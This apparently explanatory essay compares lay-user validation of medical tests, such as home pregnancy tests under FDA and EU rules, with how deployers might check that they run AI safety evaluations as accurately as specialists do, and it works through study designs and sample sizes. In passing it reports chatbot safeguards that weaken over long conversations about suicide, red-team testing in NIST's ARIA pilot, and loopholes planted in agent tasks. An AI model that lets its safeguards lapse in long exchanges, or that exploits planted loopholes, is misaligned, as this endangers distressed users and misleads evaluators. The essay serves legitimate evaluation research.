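Tests and ordinary use also differ in conversation length. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The model might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

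Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because the model could fail on each sensitive message, just as it could on each repeated attack. OpenAI also describes the failure rate rising as a conversation goes on. An evaluation made up of single questions would miss both effects, and the people most affected may be those who talk to a chatbot for hours when they are in distress.

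OpenAI has since worked with more than 170 mental health experts, which reduced the number of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. A later update focused on dangers that become clear only gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that this update improved the rate of safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in conversations about harming others.

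OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the later update. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different risks. The figures also come from OpenAI's own tests, which used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. These tests are clearly better than single questions, but the experience with simulated patients and customers is a reason to check their results against real users' conversations.

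### When an expert's test overstates the danger

When untrained users ask a model the wrong questions and misunderstand its answers, they get less help from it. This makes a model that gives medical advice less safe than its test score suggests. It probably makes a model that knows a lot about dangerous biology safer, because the danger there is that people will get too much help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. Language models already did better than experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models would help beginners do practical work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use language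 models, which were the leading ones of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. All of them had first received four hours of training in using language models. The models' safety classifiers were off, so filtering could not explain a poor result. Assessors who did not know which group a participant was in judged whether the work had succeeded.

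Very few people in either group completed the main sequence of tasks: 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the group with language models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. This difference could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who had seen only the models' scores on written tests might have expected the group with language models to do much better.

However, the trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means language models could have cut a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. A later, unplanned analysis combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Its interval, 0.74 to 2.62, also includes 1, which would mean no effect.

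The models are also from mid-2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since then. Newer ones might help beginners more, particularly if they are better at detecting what a beginner has misunderstood. The trial did not include anyone who already had the practical skills. Such a person might gain more from a model's knowledge than these participants could, so an expert's test of that knowledge could be a much better guide to the danger in their case.

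## How does medicine check for this gap, and what would the same check be for AI?

Medical regulators check for this gap by asking manufacturers to give a test to untrained people, with only its printed instructions, and to compare their results with a professional's. In an AI version of this study, specialists and deployers' staff would run the same safety evaluation on the same system. About 76 runs in each group would be enough to detect a fall in correct verdicts from 95% to 80%. Agreeing on which verdicts are correct would probably be harder than finding people to take part.

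### What regulators ask of manufacturers

By 2000 the FDA wanted manufacturers to measure how accurate home pregnancy tests were when consumers used them, and to print the result beside the laboratory figure. Most of the leaflets examined in 1989 had left out the consumer figure. The FDA's *Guidance for Over-the-Counter (OTC) Human Chorionic Gonadotropin (hCG) 510(k)s* (2000) covers applications, known as 510(k)s, to sell a new home pregnancy test on the grounds that it is equivalent to a device already on the market.

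The agency recommends splitting at least 100 fresh urine samples, each between a user and a professional. The user collects the urine and runs the test without help. The professional tests the same urine, as in Doshi's study.

A manufacturer may instead hand out coded samples. If it adds hormone to the samples, the FDA recommends including levels 10% to 20% above and below the lowest level the kit is meant to detect. The users should differ in age, background and education, and should then fill in a questionnaire about the instructions. The guidance does not specify how many of the 100 samples should come from pregnant women.

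The FDA also makes recommendations about tests used in clinics. Under a 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a doctor's office with only a basic certificate may run a test if it is simple and carries an insignificant risk of a wrong result. Tests approved for home use qualify automatically. The manufacturer of any other test must apply for a waiver, and the FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) describes the evidence the application should include.

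The study should include at least nine untrained operators at three or more sites, all ordinary staff who do the testing alongside their other duties. The FDA encourages manufacturers to choose people with the least training likely at such sites. The operators get the instructions that will come with the product but no coaching, and they may not watch or consult each other. An untrained operator tests half of each sample and a trained operator tests the other half, and neither knows the other's result.

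The recommended minimum in an earlier draft was 300 untrained users, according to The Gray Sheet's *CLIA Guidance Allows Firms To Gain Waiver Through User Comparison Studies*. Nine people can produce nearly as many results if each tests more samples, and the FDA's *Recommendations for Dual 510(k) and CLIA Waiver by Application Studies* (2020) sets a minimum of five positive and five negative samples per operator. But nine people will misunderstand a leaflet in far fewer ways than 300 would.

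The agency also wants to know what happens when people make mistakes, so the manufacturer runs a "flex study" in which it deliberately departs from the instructions. If the procedure calls for three drops, for example, the manufacturer tries every number from one to six to find which ones give wrong results. It then has to show that the device warns the operator about those mistakes or gives no result. The FDA advises against relying on training alone to prevent them.

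The European Union was slower to ask for such evidence. Its 1998 directive left manufacturers to assess the risks themselves and set no specific performance requirements, according to *Home pregnancy tests in the hands of the intended user*. *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017) replaced the directive and has applied since May 2022, according to the European Commission. Manufacturers of self-tests must now check the "performances obtained by laypersons". For pregnancy tests and most other self-tests, they must also send the results of studies with intended users to a notified body, an independent organisation that approves devices. A notified body must also approve any later change that could affect performance.

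| | FDA, home pregnancy tests | FDA, tests for untrained clinic staff | EU, self-tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Recommendation | Recommendation on how to meet a legal standard | Requirement |
| Size of the study | At least 100 urine samples | At least nine untrained operators at three sites | No number given |
| Borderline samples | 10% to 20% either side of the detection limit, if hormone is added | Samples near the cut-off | Not specified |
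| Instructions | Concise and easy to understand | Seventh-grade reading level or lower | Easy for the intended user to understand and apply |

### One pregnancy test's approval

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for K182328 describes the evidence, including such a study, for VeriClear, a digital pregnancy test from True Diagnostics. The test detects 10 IU/L of hCG and displays "YES+", "NO-" or a question mark if something has gone wrong.

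True Diagnostics measured the effects of timing and of the user separately. To study timing, it collected urine from 56 women on 11 days around their expected period. The test was positive for 69% of them five days before the period was due and for all of them one day before.

To study the effect of the user, it gave the test to 216 women with nothing but the leaflet. Sixteen were pregnant and 200 were not, and every woman's result on her own urine agreed with a professional's. A standard formula put the leaflet's reading level at grade 7.9, near the end of the seventh year of American schooling. Each woman also tested four samples with added hormone:

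| hCG in the sample | Lay users' positives | Professionals' positives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 IU/L | 0 of 216 | 0 of 216 |
| 7.5 IU/L | 108 of 216 | 108 of 216 |
| 8.5 IU/L | 150 of 216 | 150 of 216 |
| 10 IU/L | 216 of 216 | 216 of 216 |

The 100% agreement for pregnant women is based on 16 results, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 100%. If the true rate of agreement were only 79.4%, all 16 results would still agree about 2.5% of the time (0.794¹⁶ ≈ 0.025). For the 200 women who were not pregnant, the interval starts at about 98%. True Diagnostics would have needed 72 pregnant women to raise the lower limit to 95%, even with perfect agreement.

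The professionals' results are also suspiciously similar to the users'. At 7.5 and 8.5 IU/L the test is positive only some of the time, so if the professionals had run their own devices, their totals should have differed from the users' by a few positives. But the totals match exactly at both levels and for both ways of applying the urine. Four such matches would happen by chance only about once in 100,000 studies if the devices were separate.

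The professionals therefore probably read devices that the women had already run. If so, the agreement shows only that the women could read "YES+" on a screen. It can't show whether they applied the urine as well as a professional would have.

The 216 positives at 10 IU/L are better evidence because the laboratory had added a known amount of hormone, which made those results right whatever the professionals did. They show that women can run this test on prepared urine and get the right answer at its detection limit, but not how well women collect their own urine at home. Half of the participants used a simulated urine stream.

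Even an imperfect study of this kind can catch a bad product. It would easily have exposed the strip that women so often misread in Pike and Johnson's study.

### The same study for an AI evaluation

Suppose a specialist organisation publishes an evaluation for customer-service chatbots. It consists of 200 requests, a program that sends them, an automatic grader and a page of instructions. A chatbot fails if 10 or more of its answers (5%) are unsafe. To find out whether deployers can use this evaluation as well as specialists, the organisers could proceed as follows:

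1. They fix the systems to be tested, including the model version, standing instructions, filters and tools, so that everyone tests the same thing. This is the equivalent of splitting a urine sample.
2. They recruit specialists, along with the people at deployers who would really be given the job, and assign the systems to them at random.
3. They give everyone the published instructions and software, without coaching, and keep the participants from comparing results.
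4. They include some systems that clearly pass, some that clearly fail and some close to the 5% limit.
5. They record each participant's score, pass or fail verdict and written conclusion.
6. They repeat the comparison on the deployers' own products.

The instructions have to be the ones that deployers will receive. Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, similarly expects the design and leaflet submitted for approval of a home test to match those used in its successful trial. Participants should also have whatever help they would have at work. The FDA lets untrained operators call a help line if customers will have one. By the same reasoning, an engineer who would normally ask a chatbot about a confusing instruction should be free to do so during the check.

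Borderline systems need some care because a model's answers vary. A chatbot whose true rate of unsafe answers is 4% should pass, but in a random set of 200 answers it will give 10 or more unsafe ones about 28% of the time, and then even a perfect operator will fail it. The organisers could avoid this by planting the failures, much like adding a measured amount of hormone to urine. A small program between the operator and the model could answer exactly 8 requests in one system and 12 in another with prewritten text that breaks an obvious rule, such as by revealing an invented customer's password. If all the other answers are safe, the first system should always pass and the second should always fail.

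The organisers need to record the score, verdict and conclusion separately because each can be right when another is wrong. An engineer whose software drops some answers might report 1% instead of 4% and still reach the correct verdict. Another might report 4%, correctly pass the chatbot and then tell a manager that it is safe for medical advice, which the evaluation never covered. If the organisers compared only verdicts, they would miss both mistakes.

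A flex study would be useful here too. The organisers could give some participants a version that cuts the chatbot's answers short, one of the faults behind Singapore's low first score in the 2024 joint exercise, and see how many notice. If many don't, the software should check for the fault itself. The results should also include evaluations that crash or produce no score. The FDA asks manufacturers to report the share of invalid results before leaving them out of the accuracy figures. Doing so would have prevented the misleading 98.8% sensitivity in Singapore's 2007 HIV study.

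Testing the deployers' own products in the last step helps to show whether a different result comes from the people running the evaluation or from the product. Suppose a model's published rate of unsafe answers is 2%. If the specialists and the deployer's staff both get 9% on the finished product, the staff probably ran the evaluation properly, and the product behaves differently from the original model. If the specialists get 9% and the staff get 2%, the staff probably made a mistake that happened to produce the rate they expected.

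### How many runs the study needs

A run here means one person's complete attempt, from opening the instructions to giving a verdict. Suppose specialists reach the correct verdict 95% of the time and the organisers want to be able to detect a fall to 80%. The average of the two rates is 87.5%, and the usual formula for the number of runs in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.95 − 0.80)²

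The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The two terms in the square bracket come to about 0.917 and 0.383. The square of their sum is about 1.69, and dividing by 0.0225 gives just over 75, so each group needs 76 runs. A more cautious calculation for an exact test gives about 88 runs per group.

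Smaller losses take many more runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 435 runs in each group. Showing that a gap is small also takes more data than finding a large one. If both groups are right 95% of the time, the organisers would need about 300 runs in each to show that the staff are no more than five percentage points worse.

The runs also have to be independent, which in practice means 76 different people in each group, because an engineer who misunderstands the instructions will probably make the same mistake every time. If each person did four runs and the correlation between one person's results were 0.2, the organisers would need 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many runs, or about 122 in each group, but only 31 people per group. If one engineer started the program 76 times, the results would reflect only the model's randomness and that engineer's habits.

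The mix of systems also affects the result. Staff might do as well as specialists on obvious cases but much worse on borderline ones, as users of pregnancy strips do. If the study included enough obvious cases, the overall gap would almost disappear. The organisers should therefore report results for borderline systems separately, and they would need 76 runs per group on those systems alone to detect the same fall.

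### Ordinary people in NIST's ARIA programme

The nearest existing effort is NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In a report of the same name, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip. These tasks are harmless, but each stands in for a more serious risk. A plot spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold.

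NIST tested the applications in three ways. It sent them fixed prompts, had people try to make the applications break their rules, and had other people use them normally until they got the information they wanted. NIST intends the third method, called field testing, to show the good and bad effects of regular use.

The full pilot report, by NIST (2025), includes example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The headline scores for the three methods are averages of different sets of questions. The table below averages only the five questions that expert annotators answered for all three methods:

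| Application's task | Fixed prompts | People trying to break the rules | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Discussing a series | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Planning meals | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The trip planner looked about three times as risky in ordinary use as it did on the fixed prompts, while the meal planner looked less than half as risky. So a deployer could not have corrected the fixed-prompt scores by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

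However, each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, and one meal planner prompt asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". One or two odd prompts could have a large effect on such a short test. NIST is still developing a way to calculate the uncertainty in these scores, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

ARIA also measures something different from a lay-user study. Its lay participants, like those in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, used the product but did not run the evaluation. Their results can show how an application behaves in use, but not whether a deployer's staff would get the same score as NIST. In September 2026 NIST published its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the parts of such an evaluation. If a deployer and NIST each followed the manual to test the same application, comparing their results would begin to show whether the score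 depends on who runs the evaluation.

### When there is no agreed right answer

The laboratory could check VeriClear because the amount of hCG in a sample doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The company measured it against a World Health Organization standard, a reference preparation of the hormone with an agreed strength. The European Union requires manufacturers to use such reference materials where they exist. But the FDA warned in 2000 that a common standard could not by itself make all hCG tests agree, because the hormone is a complex molecule and different antibodies recognise different parts of it.

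AI safety evaluations often have nothing comparable. In the ARIA pilot, annotators were asked 741 times whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times (15%). The rules concerned plot spoilers, recipes and travel directions. Judging whether a chatbot had responded safely to somebody in distress would presumably be harder.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes "test packets" that set out what counts as unsafe behaviour for a particular application. In the pilot, an application broke its rules if it gave out prohibited information or withheld permitted information. Written rules give annotators a shared standard, but they do not settle every case, as the 111 undecided cases show.

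If a manufacturer compares a new test with a method that is not an established reference, the FDA may ask it to report the percentage of agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. An AI study should do the same wherever the failures were not planted. If deployers' staff agree with specialists on 95% of verdicts, this is evidence that the staff can follow the procedure, but both groups could still be wrong. For example, if they all use the same lenient grader, they will agree perfectly and miss the same dangerous answers.

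Some unsafe behaviour is easier to verify. A program can confirm that an agent deleted a protected file, revealed a password or used one of the loopholes that Efroni plants in tasks. A first lay-user study should start with behaviour of this kind. For harder subjects, such as medical advice, a panel of experts could agree on the verdicts in advance and drop the cases on which they disagree. This would give the study a usable standard but make it easier than real work, because deployers probably find the disputed cases hardest.

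### Whether any rule requires it

The European Union's rules for medical tests already apply to some AI products. Under these rules, software counts as a diagnostic device if its manufacturer specifically intends it for diagnosis, while general-purpose software does not, even when it is used in a hospital. A company that sells an app for reading pregnancy strips from a photograph would therefore probably need a study with ordinary users, but a company whose general chatbot can read the same photograph would not, although a woman might rely on its answer just as much.

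AI rules are less demanding on this point. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to test them in real-world conditions, but it does not require developers to compare specialists' results with lay users'. ARIA's participants submitted their applications voluntarily. Some national laws or industry codes may require such a comparison, particularly for medical or financial products that have their own regulators.

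### Cost and speed

The amount of work in a full lay-user study depends mainly on how long one run takes. If a packaged evaluation takes half a day, 152 runs would take about 600 hours of people's time. At the 50 to 100 hours per product common in Singapore's pilot, the same study would take 7,600 to 15,200 hours, or several years of work for one person. A full study is therefore realistic for packaged evaluations but rarely for custom ones. For custom evaluations, two or three teams could test the same product and discuss their differences, as the government institutes did with Llama.

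The study would still be useful if the model went out of date before the study finished, which developers may raise as an objection. It would test the evaluation, so its results would apply to later models as long as the evaluation worked in the same way. Similarly, a manufacturer of pregnancy tests does not repeat its lay-user study for every box it sells. The organisers would need a new study after rewriting the instructions or extending a chatbot evaluation to agents. Developers could release a new model without waiting for the full study. It would usually be enough to check the grader against human verdicts on a sample of the model's answers, in case the model fails in ways that are new to the grader.

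Organisers can also save time by using untrained operators from the start. The FDA lets manufacturers submit one set of studies, run by untrained people, for both permission to sell a test and the waiver, and expects this will often be the fastest route. An organisation has to try out the software on somebody before it publishes an evaluation. If it recruits deployers' staff, it will discover confusing instructions while they are still easy to change.

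The benefit is largest when many companies use the same evaluation. Suppose 1,000 deployers run it and unclear instructions reduce correct verdicts from 95% to 80%. That would produce about 150 extra wrong verdicts, so spending 600 hours to find the problem first seems worthwhile. Some of those verdicts would only delay a safe product, but others would let an unsafe one reach customers. For medical tests, the FDA generally expects closer agreement between untrained and trained operators when a wrong result could do more harm, and the same principle would suit AI.

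The study would bring little direct benefit to a deployer that runs no evaluations and relies on published scores. Such a company would gain more by hiring someone to repeat the evaluation on its finished product and by watching a sample of real customers use it. Without recruiting 152 people, a few dozen prompts per version can be enough to detect a change as large as some that further training has caused.
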